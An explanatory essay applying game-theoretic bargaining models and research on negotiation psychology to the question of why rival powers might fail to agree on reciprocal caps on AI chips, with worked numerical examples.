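# Bargaining over limits on strategic inputs when each side's leverage is hard to measure

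## What is a limit on a strategic input, and what counts as leverage?

Rival states sometimes agree to limit a resource that feeds their rivalry, such as warships or weapons for an ally in someone else's war. Researchers have begun to propose similar deals for AI chips. Suppose two powers are each considering a cap on the number of AI chips they install. Each knows roughly how many chips it owns, but not how much the other's chips are worth to the other. It doesn't know how good an AI model the rival's engineers can train on them, whether the rival wants them mainly for its armed forces or for its industry, or how much giving some up would hurt the rival. A cap of one million chips each might eliminate the first power's lead and barely affect the second, or the reverse, and both governments have to accept or refuse before they can find out.

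*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out such a deal in some detail. It proposes a coalition under a US-China executive council. Coalition members would locate and consolidate their existing AI chips, track the production of new ones and forbid the largest training runs. Governments are far from agreeing to this. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, but the experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect them to take up comprehensive AI governance.

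### The terms of a bargain

A strategic input is a resource that contributes to the outcome of a contest without deciding it alone. Examples include warship tonnage, arms for a proxy, AI chips and rare earths (metals used in powerful magnets, among other things). *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) argues that people often apply the word "strategic" to whatever suits their agenda, and it proposes a test based on "rivalrous externalities". An externality is an effect on people outside a transaction, and it is rivalrous when one state's gain comes at another's expense. A company that buys chips weighs its own profit but has little reason to weigh how the purchase affects its country's standing against a rival, which is why governments intervene.

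Rivals are in indirect competition when they struggle through supplies, technology or third parties without fighting each other directly. A reciprocal limit is an agreement in which each side restrains its own input because the other does the same. Such limits closely resemble arms control, which Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined broadly to include any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) accepts that definition and argues that such deals require each side to judge that the other sees a benefit in the deal, but do not require good relations or trust. The terms need not be equal either. Between the world wars, the United States and Britain held Japan to a ratio of ten to six in naval strength. *The Purposes of Arms Control* cites this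 as a case of states seeking relative advantage through a limit.

Whether a limit is worth signing depends on each side's outside option, which is what it expects to get without an agreement. The political scientist Fearon gives an example in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Two players must divide $100. Either can refuse to bargain and fight instead, in which case each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. These splits make up the bargaining range, the set of terms that both sides prefer to no agreement. In general, if the stake is worth 1, side A wins with probability *p*, and the costs of the fight are *c*A and *c*B, then the range of shares for A runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B, and its width is the sum of the two sides' costs.

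Fearon wrote about war, but his arithmetic also applies to a costly race. Suppose that leadership in AI is worth 100 to either power, that A has a 60 percent chance of winning an unrestricted race, and that racing costs each side 15. A expects 45 from the race and B expects 25, so any deal that gives A between 45 and 75 leaves both better off. Chips suit this model fairly well, because it assumes that the parties can divide the stake finely, and a cap on chips can be set at any number. The model's weak point is the 60 percent, which is an estimate based on what each side thinks the chips will do. If both governments are optimistic, they can fail to see that a range of mutually beneficial deals exists.

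### Chips, data centres and computing power

An AI chip is a processor built to do very large numbers of simple calculations at once, as the neural networks behind current AI systems require. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, which are multiples of the speed of one H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. A data centre is the building that houses the chips and their networking, power supply and cooling. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of an Amazon system of 20,000 H100s. At 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, the system draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

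Developers use this equipment for training and inference. In training, they run a model over huge amounts of data and adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. In inference, they run the trained model to do things like answer a question, translate a page or write code. A training run takes vastly more computing than a single answer, but a popular model gives many answers, and inference takes most of the total. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* collects company estimates of inference's share that range from 60 to 90 percent, though they are some years old and do not all measure the same thing.

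A cap on installed chips constrains both training and inference, whereas a cap on the size of training runs leaves a state free to run as many copies of an existing model as its chips allow. The 2025 draft agreement covers both chips and training. It would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The largest runs of 2025 probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to an expert assessment summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The ban would therefore begin at about a hundredth of the compute that leading developers were already using for their largest runs.

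An export control is a government rule that forbids certain sales abroad or requires a licence for them. On 7 October 2022 the United States barred the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI and restricted the equipment and software used to make them. It did not restrict consumer products such as gaming chips. China has since imposed its own export controls on raw materials for chipmaking. These one-sided restrictions on what a rival may buy differ from a reciprocal limit, in which a state restrains itself.

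### Using an input and withholding it

"Leverage" can mean two things, which people often confuse. The first is the value of using an input. For example, having more chips makes it possible to train better models and serve more users, no matter who made the chips. The second is the power to withhold an input from somebody who needs it.

The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, describe a country that threatens to stop supplying goods to another unless it gets its way. The target gives in if obeying would hurt it less than losing the supply. So the threat can extract no more than the target would lose from the cutoff after finding the best substitutes it can. Market share alone is a poor guide to that loss. Clayton and colleagues argue that power rises disproportionately as a supplier nears full control, so that a supplier with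 95 percent of a market is in a far stronger position than one with 85 percent. If a supplier with 95 percent cuts a customer off, the remaining sellers must grow twentyfold to fill the gap, whereas at 85 percent they must grow less than sevenfold. By the same reasoning, most of the dominant supplier's loss of power to a rival comes early, as the rival grows from 1 percent of the market to 10.

A side can be strong in one kind of leverage and weak in the other. A country that imports all its chips may train excellent models on them, but it has no chips to withhold and its supplier can put pressure on it. China's position in 2025 was closer to the reverse. American export controls denied it the best AI chips, but its magnets and rare earths went into American cars and defence equipment. William Reinsch, a trade specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington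 think tank, argues in CSIS's *Leverage* that Beijing was slow to license those exports partly out of bureaucratic caution and partly to signal that it had leverage. He thinks Washington had assumed at the outset that China would have to yield because its economy was in trouble.

The mismatch seems to go beyond one episode. The economists David Yang and Ernest Liu built a framework to measure how much pressure a country can exert by threatening to disrupt trade. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners and that the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). Their measure covers trade in general, so it doesn't show who is stronger in chips. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, the American hold on semiconductors is stronger than the Chinese hold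 on rare earths because it would last longer if both sides pushed to the limit.

Using one kind of leverage can also weaken the other. Selling chips to a rival keeps it dependent but lets it use them, while refusing to sell denies it the chips but gives it a reason to build its own. Clayton and colleagues found that Chinese firms responded to American semiconductor controls by raising their domestic research and development. Some critics conclude that Washington acted too early and should have kept China reliant on foreign supply for longer. Others reply that China was already working towards independence well before the October 2022 controls, so waiting would have achieved little. The two sides disagree about how much of the Chinese effort the controls caused, which cannot be determined just from a rise in research spending after the controls.

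The distinction matters to negotiators because a cap on installed chips restrains use but not the power to withhold, while a promise to license exports restrains that power but not use, and may add to the other side's stock. Reinsch, writing before the text of the June 2025 US-China deal was public, read it as a trade of rare earths for export controls, in which each side eased restrictions on something the other needed. Even concessions of the same kind may not match, because a government can stop issuing magnet licences next month but cannot recall a chip already in a rival's data centre.

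The power to withhold an input is hard to measure because the strongest threats never show up in trade statistics. The target complies, so nobody carries them out. Clayton and colleagues try to get round this by having language models read company earnings calls and analysts' reports, where executives discuss threats that governments have made but not carried out. But these sources record what firms choose to tell investors, not what a government would concede.

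### From input to advantage

Each side fears the other's lead in AI, but they would limit chips instead, mostly because nobody can write a lead into a treaty. The parties would have to agree on what counts as being ahead, and by the time they could observe a lead, the limit would have failed. Chips are physical objects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists the properties that make them governable: large installations are easy to detect, an owner can keep others from using the chips, their performance is measurable, and a handful of firms dominate key steps of their production. Data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, have almost none of these properties. Anyone who gets hold of a published method can copy it at almost no cost.

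The same paper warns that computing power is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Chips supply computing power, developers turn it into capable models and the capacity to run them, and a state turns those into military, economic or political gain. Each step adds uncertainty about how much advantage the chips will give.

A limit on a strategic input such as computing power starts with a quantity, which can be hard to check. Most large data centres show up in satellite images, but an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial site, and an observer who finds the building can't tell from that what runs in it. A limit therefore needs verification, which is how each side checks that the other is keeping to the terms. It also has to guard against breakout, in which one side abandons the limit, openly or secretly, fast enough to gain an advantage before the other can respond.

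Chips may also differ in quality, including their speed, memory and how quickly they exchange data with neighbouring chips. A chip that is excellent for inference may be mediocre for a large training run. Negotiators can agree on a counting rule, which sets how much each item counts against the limit whatever its true value, for example by counting chips in H100-equivalents. This settles how to count the chips, but chips that count the same may still perform differently.

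How well a side uses its chips is harder to see. Better algorithms get more from the same hardware, and analysts call computing power adjusted for such improvements "effective compute". If a new method halves the computing power needed for a given result, a state under a fixed cap benefits as much as if it had doubled its stock of chips, but inspectors would find no extra chips. Suppose a government knows its rival's chip count to within 10 percent, the average quality to within a factor of 1.5 and the efficiency of use to within a factor of three. These errors multiply, so if all three run in the same direction, the rival's effective compute is about five times the government's best estimate, or a fifth of it.

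Even a perfect figure for effective compute would not establish how capable a model is. Researchers have found that a model's error on its training task tends to follow a power law, so each doubling of compute cuts the error by roughly the same proportion. Halving the number of chips therefore does not halve capability. Performance on particular tasks, including the ones a rival worries about, can also jump suddenly while average error falls smoothly, though some researchers attribute part of the suddenness to all-or-nothing scoring.

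The last link is the value of the advantage, which depends on what its holder plans to do with it. A government that wants AI chiefly to automate its factories may lose little if it gets a given model two years late. One that expects a short window of military superiority could see the same delay as losing the whole contest. The same cap could therefore be a much larger sacrifice for one government than for the other, even if they own identical chips and use them equally well.

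## Why can rivals who would both gain from a limit fail to agree on one?

A contest uses up things that both sides value, so there is a range of deals that both would prefer to it. Fearon argues that an explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides failed to reach one of these deals. Several familiar explanations don't do this. The lack of a world government leaves states free to fight, but doesn't explain why they would choose something that makes both worse off than a deal would. Nor is it enough that each side expected to gain more than it lost, since a settlement could have given each of them more still.

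Fearon accepts two explanations. One is private information about a side's strength or resolve, which its rival cannot check and which the side has a motive to misstate. The other is a commitment problem, in which a side has trouble trusting a promise that its rival will later have reason to break. He also considers disputes over things that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but thinks governments can usually make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over supposedly indivisible stakes are really commitment problems.

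### Disagreement about who would win

In the earlier example of a race for AI leadership, worth 100 to either power and costing each of them 15, both agreed that A had a 60 percent chance of winning. Suppose instead that A puts its own chance at 70 percent and B puts its own at 65. A then expects 55 from the race and B expects 50, so no division of the 100 can give both sides as much as they expect from racing. In general, the bargaining range vanishes when the sum of the two sides' estimates of their own chances exceeds 1 by more than their combined costs as a share of the prize.

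Fearon gives the example of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russia's leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved over the previous decade. Russia saw no need to compromise with a country it considered weaker and rejected a series of Japanese proposals.

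Two perfectly rational governments with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. If they disagree, either one knows something the other doesn't, or they have reasoned differently about a question too complicated for them. Fearon's theory is about the first case, but he admits that the second may matter more. He argued that if secret strength were often important, leaders would treat a rival's tough stance as a sign that the rival was stronger than they had thought, but he knew of no clear instance of this. The second case is relevant to chips because nobody has good data on what a million of them will be worth in five years, so two governments could share all their secrets and still disagree.

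Governments can also fail to reach a deal when they agree about the odds of winning. Fearon models a state that makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing what a fight would cost the other. In the AI race, suppose both sides agree that A has a 60 percent chance of winning, and A thinks B's cost of racing is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 30. B would certainly accept a demand for 60, because it would keep 40 and can't get more than that by racing. But A does best by asking for 67.5. B accepts if racing would cost it more than 7.5, which has a 75 percent chance of being true, and A ends up with about 62 on average. The other 25 percent of the time, the two sides race, though both would have preferred a deal at 60. A's demand is still rational, because the better terms it usually gets are worth the risk.

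### Promises that one side will want to break

A limit that suits both sides when they sign it may not last. Fearon shows that an advantage from striking first narrows the range of deals that can hold, and an advantage from breaking out of a limit first has the same effect. Suppose that winning the AI race is worth 100, and that A would win 80 percent of the time if it secretly broke out of a cap, but only 45 percent of the time if B broke out first. If racing takes 15 from each side's payoff, A needs at least 65 from a deal to keep to it, and B needs at least 40 (55 for its chance of winning after breaking out, minus 15). These add up to 105, which is more than the 100 available, so no deal holds, although many would be better for both than the race. Faster detection would reduce the gain from breaking out and could allow some deals to hold.

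An expected shift in power can prevent a deal even if nobody cheats. Suppose a disputed territory yields 1 a year and both sides value each year's income at 90 percent of the income of the year before, so the whole stream is worth 10. B would win a war 60 percent of the time today but only 30 percent of the time from next year on, and a war would cost it 1. Fighting now is therefore worth 5 to B. If it waits, A will be strong enough next year to demand 80 percent of the territory's income for good. Even if A gave B everything this year, B would get 1 now and 1.8 from all later years, or 2.8 in total. Both sides would prefer a lasting division close to the present balance, but A cannot commit itself not to use its future strength. In Fearon's account, B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if each government understands the other's motives perfectly.

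Sometimes rivals fail to agree because the concession itself would shift the balance of power between them. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. A cap on chips could cause the same problem. If the leading power freezes its stock for five years while its rival catches up, the rival will negotiate the renewal as an equal, whatever it promises today.

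According to Fearon, this kind of concession leads to war only if the smallest possible transfer causes a large jump in one side's chances. A government can give up chips in small batches and watch what the other side does, so the problem should be milder than with a fortress or an island, unless some threshold of computing power brings a sudden gain in capability. A limit can also solve a commitment problem. In Fearon's model, the rising side may gain by giving away some of its new strength, because this removes the other side's reason to attack. A cap that the other side could verify would have much the same effect.

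Some governments distrust a rival so completely that they see no point in bargaining. In *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, Fearon mentions the belief that nobody could enforce a deal with Saddam Hussein over Iraq's pursuit of nuclear weapons, which worked against a negotiated solution before the second Gulf war. But he also notes that long conflicts often end in a negotiated settlement, which is hard to explain if a lack of trust alone caused them.

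### When an exchange of restraint suits both sides

Some simple arithmetic shows how small an error can prevent a deal. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers, and does not come from the literature. Let *a* be the net cost to a side of giving up one unit of its own input, after subtracting the money it saves, and let *b* be its gain when the rival gives up one unit. Suppose that B gives up *r* units for every unit that A gives up. A accepts if *r* is at least *a*A/*b*A, and B accepts if *r* is no more than *b*B/*a*B. Some ratio suits both only if

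(*a*A/*b*A) × (*a*B/*b*B) ≤ 1.

The table assumes that the two sides are alike, with a true *a* of 1 and a true *b* of 1.2.

| What each side believes | *a* | *b* | Product | Least A accepts | Most B gives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true values, with full compliance | 1 | 1.2 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.20 | Deal possible |
| Its own concession costs 30% more than it does | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 0.92 | No deal |
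| The rival will make only 80% of its promised cuts | 1 | 0.96 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.96 | No deal |
| The rival's input matters 30% more than it does, but verification works | 1 | 1.56 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 1.56 | Wider range |

With these numbers, the deal disappears once each side overrates its own concession by more than 20 percent or expects less than about 83 percent compliance. If only one side overrates its concession by 30 percent, the product is 0.90 and a deal is still possible. If both sides exaggerate their own inputs and the rival's by 30 percent, the errors cancel and the product returns to 0.69. Exaggeration therefore threatens a deal when a side inflates its own sacrifice more than the other side's. Whether rivals tend to do this is a question for psychology.

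A side that signs out of exaggerated fear may regret it. In the last row of the table, where the ratio is 1.5, B believes it gains 0.06 but actually loses 0.3, so it will have a reason to leave once it finds out.

In a purely relative contest, each side cares only about its position compared with the other's. Giving up a unit then hurts a side as much as the rival giving one up helps it, so *a* equals *b* and the product is 1. Both sides can accept only a one-for-one trade, and neither gains from it, so any doubt about compliance is enough to prevent a deal. The range in the first row exists only because *a* is smaller than *b*, for instance because cutting back saves money or because the rival's input creates a danger beyond the loss of relative position. The arithmetic assumes that every unit is worth the same, which would not be true of very deep cuts.

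### What exaggeration costs

Deals can fail even if neither side makes a mistake or expects the other to cheat. In the first row of the table, A would accept 0.83 units from B for each of its own, but it would rather have 1.1, so it has a reason to say it can't take less. B has a matching reason to say it can't give more than 0.9. If both stick to these claims, they miss a deal that would have helped them both.

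Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under certain conditions no set of bargaining rules can fully remove this problem. The theorem covers one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object. Each party knows their own valuation of the object and treats the other's as a random draw from a known range. The draws are independent, every value in each range is possible, and the two ranges overlap. Both parties care only about their expected money gain, either can refuse to take part, and no outsider subsidises them. Under these conditions, no procedure produces a sale in every case where the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

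A seller who admits to a low valuation gives up the chance of a high price, so the rules have to compensate the seller for being honest. They have to do the same for the buyer, and the trade doesn't yield enough to compensate both. If both valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an outsider would need to contribute at least 1/6 on average, which is as much as the entire expected gain from trade. This result can fail if the possible valuations don't fill a continuous range. Suppose the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile sale, and neither party has a reason to lie.

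Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a procedure in which a buyer and a seller submit sealed offers. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at a price between the two. When the price is the midpoint and valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the seller asks for two-thirds of their valuation plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two-thirds of theirs plus 1/12. A seller with a valuation of 0.5 then asks for 0.58 and a buyer with a valuation of 0.7 offers 0.55, so they fail to trade although both could have gained. They trade only if the buyer's valuation is higher by at least 1/4, which happens about 28 percent of the time, whereas a trade would be worthwhile half the time.

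Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure yields a larger expected gain in this example. The parties miss only the sales with the least to gain, so they still capture about 84 percent of the possible value. If limits work similarly, rivals will mostly fail to agree on limits with modest benefits, and they are more likely to agree on one that both see as preventing a disaster.

Real people don't follow these formulas exactly. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, a report on eight experiments with this procedure, found that subjects captured a large part of the gains and behaved roughly as the linear rules predict. But bargainers with no earlier rounds to learn from, such as two governments negotiating the first cap on AI chips, may not know how much the other side shades its offers. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, calculates that if each party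 assumes the other's offer is random, both are too aggressive and trade only 12.5 percent of the time. If each instead expects the other to be that aggressive, both ask for less and trade about 35 percent of the time, more often than in equilibrium.

### From buyers and sellers to states

Governments negotiating a limit resemble the buyer and seller in some ways. Each knows better than the other what its own input is worth to it, each can walk away, and usually no outsider pays them to agree. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, apply the same kind of mathematics to states and find that the outcome depends heavily on what the states are uncertain about.

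If rivals are unsure only about each other's costs, some procedures always avoid a conflict. When both sides know that A has a 60 percent chance of winning the AI race, a split of 60 for A and 40 for B leaves both better off than racing, whatever racing costs them. The split doesn't depend on what either side says about its costs, so neither gains by lying. The earlier demand for 67.5 carried a risk only because A was free to set the terms.

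Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with. Suppose that A knows whether its chance of winning is 80 percent or 40 percent, that B considers these equally likely, and that racing costs each side 5. If A is strong, it won't take less than 75. B expects to win 40 percent of the time on average, so it won't take less than 35, and these demands add up to more than 100. Offering better terms to a strong A than to a weak one doesn't help, because a weak A would claim to be strong. If racing costs each side 15 instead, the minimum demands fall to 65 and 25, and one deal can satisfy both sides whether A is strong or weak. Fey and Ramsay prove more generally that when the costs of war are low, every procedure with voluntary agreements leaves some chance of war. Much of the uncertainty about chips seems to be of this kind, because a rival can't observe how much strength they provide.

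War also differs from trade in that it always wastes something, so both states know that some peaceful settlement would be better, whereas a buyer and a seller may have nothing to gain from a sale. A limit on one input falls between these cases. The race is wasteful, but a chip cap might still hurt one power at every ratio the other would accept, and neither knows beforehand whether it would. The original theorem may therefore fit chip negotiations better than war. States also have no court to hold them to a contract. Fey and Ramsay assume that either side can back out at any stage, even after learning something about the other's strength from the talks, which makes a safe agreement harder to design.

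Other differences may help. The theorem assumes that traders are neutral about risk, but *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, shows that two parties can reach every worthwhile trade if they are sufficiently risk-averse. A government that fears losing a race more than it wants to win one might be risk-averse enough. Real negotiators can also make many offers and learn from the replies. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (1984) models such talks when neither side can commit itself, and finds that the parties often agree only after a delay that reduces their gains. In an arms race, both sides keep building during that delay.

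### Why governments don't just tell the truth

Rivals could avoid many of these failures by showing each other what they have, but a government that reveals a weakness gets worse terms. If it admits that its engineers get poor results from its chips, or that the race is straining its budget, the other side learns how little that government would settle for. Even an interest in talks can look like weakness. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, writes that supporters of arms control in Washington, Beijing and Moscow have to worry about seeming too eager, because the other side may then demand concessions in unrelated disputes. He suggests that the more American officials stress the value of a hotline, the more Beijing can show its resolve by not answering.

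A country can lose an advantage by revealing it. In 1904, Japan might have got a compromise if Russia had known how well prepared Japan was. But Russia had no reason to take Japan's word for it, and explaining the war plan would have made the plan less likely to work. A country with a better way of training AI models has the same problem, because a rival shown enough detail to be convinced could copy the method. Inspections carry a similar risk, and the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have studied how monitoring an arms deal can endanger the side being inspected.

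Statements that a state can make without risk or sacrifice often don't help. In Fearon's take-it-or-leave-it model, B can first announce how willing it is to fight. If A asked for less after hearing a tough announcement, B would make that announcement whether or not it was true, so A learns nothing and makes the same demand as before. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning changed little in Berlin, where the German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

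A government can show its determination more convincingly by taking on a burden. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would be embarrassing to abandon. Such a signal works only if a less determined government would not want to send it. But the most convincing signals, such as mobilisation, also make war more likely, and they can leave both governments unable to back down.

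Talk isn't always worthless, however. In *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, Trager (2013) changes one assumption in a model similar to Fearon's, so that both sides share the benefits of avoiding conflict instead of one side taking everything it can with an ultimatum. A larger demand then makes a state look more willing to fight for a better outcome, even if the state gives up nothing by making it. So such statements may carry some information in talks where neither power can dictate the terms.

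Costly signals are especially awkward in a contest over inputs, because the obvious way to show resolve is to buy more of the input. A government that builds a huge data centre shows it is willing to pay for the race, but it also adds to the stock that a limit was supposed to restrain, and its rival may respond by building one too. The data centre also doesn't show how well the government uses its chips. Giving up some chips first would avoid the build-up, but the government would lose something it could have traded for concessions, and its rival might see the move as the eagerness that Weisiger describes.

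## Does mistrust make each side overestimate the other?

A government considering a cap on AI chips can make three mistakes. It can overestimate how many chips its rival has or how dangerous they are. It can overestimate how much giving up its own chips would hurt. And it can wrongly expect the rival to make only some of the cuts it promises. Mistrust can contribute to all three, but not all of them make a deal harder to reach.

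In the earlier arithmetic on exchanges of restraint, no exchange suited both sides when both overrated their own concessions by 30 percent, or when both expected only 80 percent of the promised cuts. Overrating the rival's chips by 30 percent left more room for a deal, as long as verification worked. But a side that fears its rival's chips can also come to trust its promises less. If each side thinks the other's chips are 30 percent more dangerous than they are, and also expects only 60 percent compliance, there is again no exchange that suits both. A frightened government may therefore want a limit more than a relaxed one does, provided it can check the other side's cuts.

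Overestimating the rival's chip stock is less helpful. Suppose A believes that B has 1.2 million chips, and B truthfully declares 1 million. A will conclude that B is hiding 200,000. Even if inspectors visit every declared site and find exactly what B listed, A can still suppose that the missing chips are somewhere else, so its overestimate gives it a reason to doubt B's promises.

### Why both sides aim high

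Planners can overestimate a rival without being confused or dishonest. Suppose a planner must choose a single figure for the rival's stock of chips and thinks the true number is equally likely to be anywhere between 600,000 and 1.4 million. If errors in both directions did the same harm, the planner would choose the midpoint, 1 million. But suppose each chip missed does three times as much harm as each chip wrongly included, because a country that prepares for too little may lose the contest, while one that prepares for too much only wastes money. The best choice is then 1.2 million, which has a 75 percent chance of being at least as high as the true number. In general, if each chip missed does harm *u* and each chip wrongly included does harm *o*, the planner should choose the figure that has a probability of *u*/(*u* + *o*) of being at least as high as the true number.

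The rival's planners face the same choice. If both countries own 1 million chips, each prepares for the other to have 1.2 million and sees itself as 200,000 behind. Each may then buy 200,000 more to catch up, which raises the other's next estimate.

The margin depends on how uncertain the planner is. If the range were only 900,000 to 1.1 million, the same planner would choose 1.05 million. Margins can also compound when different analysts add them at different stages. If one adds 20 percent to the number of chips, another adds 20 percent to their quality and a third adds 20 percent to how well the rival uses them, the result is 73 percent too high.

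This caution makes sense for deciding how much to build, but it misleads negotiators who treat the planning figure as the best estimate of what the rival has. A government can avoid this by asking its analysts for a middle estimate as well. Caution can also make estimates too low, because a finance ministry that fears waste more than defeat has a reason to reduce the figure.

### Does a plan look worse when a rival proposes it?

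In the 1980s, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Interviewers told some people that the plan came from President Reagan, some that it came from unnamed policy analysts, and some that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. When the plan was attributed to Reagan, 90 percent thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The share was 80 percent for the analysts and 44 percent for Gorbachev. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross 1995) uses the term "reactive devaluation" for thinking less of a proposal because the adversary made it. Compared with the analysts' figure, Reagan's name raised the share by 10 points and Gorbachev's lowered it by 36, so suspicion of the adversary had more effect than trust in the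 president.

The pedestrians may not have made a mistake. Somebody who knows little about missiles can learn something from who proposed a treaty. Suppose half of all possible treaties are good for the United States, and a Soviet leader would propose 80 percent of the bad ones but only 40 percent of the good ones. A treaty he proposes then has a one in three chance of being good for the United States, down from one in two. The survey shows that the pedestrians reacted to the source, but not whether they reacted too much.

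Soviet officials had some reason to discount American proposals because of where they came from. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of superpower arms control, the United States had long sought to limit Soviet advantages in numbers while leaving its own high technology unconstrained. In the 1980s the Reagan and Bush administrations spoke of strategic stability, but they adapted the idea to shift the nuclear balance in America's favour.

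Another experiment that Ross described is harder to explain as a sensible inference. Undergraduates imagined that they had worked without pay for a professor, who had then relied on their research in an article. The professor might reward them with $900 or with credit as a co-author. Students who heard that the professor had offered the money rated the credit as more valuable, and those who heard that the offer was credit preferred the money. They could learn nothing from the offer about what either reward was worth to them. This looks like bias, though the students were only imagining the situation.

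Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, tested the idea on people living through a conflict. In the first study, Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli-written peace plan less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians rather than to Israel's government. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both thought less of a Palestinian plan when they believed it came from the other side. The third examined whether people interpret a plan's terms differently depending on its source. This could easily happen with a chip agreement, since a phrase like "civilian use" might seem harmless from an ally but look like a loophole from a rival.

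The second study also found that people could be suspicious of their own government's proposals. Jewish hawks, but not Jewish doves, thought that a proposal attributed to the dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people and good for the Palestinians. A government that negotiates a limit may therefore face the same suspicion from some of its own citizens.

A rival's rejection can make a concession more appealing to the side that offered it. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Israeli Jews read a news report about an Israeli concession and rated the concession more highly if the report said that the Palestinians had rejected it. People seem to treat the other side's approval as evidence against a deal, which could make agreement harder because both sides have to approve it.

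Distrust of the other side appears to affect people's willingness to compromise. In one simulated lawsuit, people playing the plaintiff were less willing to accept an offer from the defendant than the same offer from a mediator, but only if they had heard that the defendant had treated them badly. If they had heard that the defendant had been polite and respectful, they were as willing to accept the offer from either source. In *Psychological correlates of support for compromise*, Maoz and McCauley found a related pattern in a representative sample of 550 Israeli Jewish adults surveyed in 2002. Those who thought that any improvement for the Palestinians must come at Israel's expense tended to oppose compromise. Because the survey was taken at a single time, it can't show whether the belief caused the opposition or resulted from it.

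### Why equal cuts can feel unequal

Two governments might believe each other completely and still both feel short-changed because of concession aversion, the tendency to give one's own concessions more weight than equal concessions received. It follows from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point and feel the losses more strongly. In Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, the political scientist Jonathan Renshon says that a loss has about 2.5 times the psychological impact of an equal gain. If two countries each give up 100 missiles, each feels the loss of its own 100 more than the benefit of the other's cut, so the exchange seems unfair to both.

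The figure of 2.5 comes from people's feelings about money, so we shouldn't expect it to hold for a defence ministry's view of its weapons. If it did, each side would want the rival's cut to be worth at least 2.5 times what it lost by its own, and in the earlier arithmetic the rival's cut was worth only 1.2 times as much. That would rule out most arms control, yet the superpowers signed treaties that cut missiles on both sides. People also seem to feel little loss when they part with things they always meant to trade, as a shopkeeper does with stock, so a government that bought some of its missiles to bargain with may give them up easily.

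The starting point matters as much as the size of the loss. In another simulated lawsuit, over a $28,000 loss, subjects chose between a certain $21,000 settlement and a trial with roughly even chances of winning $10,000 or $28,000. One group learned that half the loss was medical bills, which insurance had already repaid, and half was the value of their car. For the other group, the car accounted for $24,000, so the settlement would not replace it. The first group overwhelmingly took the settlement, while the second was more likely to go to trial, although both faced the same sums and the trial was worth only $19,000 on average. A country that expects to lead in AI may likewise see an equal cap as a certain loss and prefer to gamble on the race.

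Maresca (2025), in *Cognitive Biases are Critical in Conflict Bargaining*, built these ideas into a bargaining model and found that they can make conflict unavoidable even without private information or commitment problems. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI leadership is worth 100, both sides have an even chance of winning, and racing costs each of them 10. Each expects 40 from the race, so by the usual reasoning both should prefer to split the 100 equally. But suppose both feel entitled to 60, feel losses 2.5 times as strongly as gains, and feel both in proportion to their square roots, so that a loss four times as large feels only twice as bad. An equal split leaves each side 10 short of its target, for a score of −7.9. The race gives each an even chance of finishing 30 above its target or 70 below, for an average score of −7.7. Both therefore choose the race, and any unequal split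 would be even worse for one of them.

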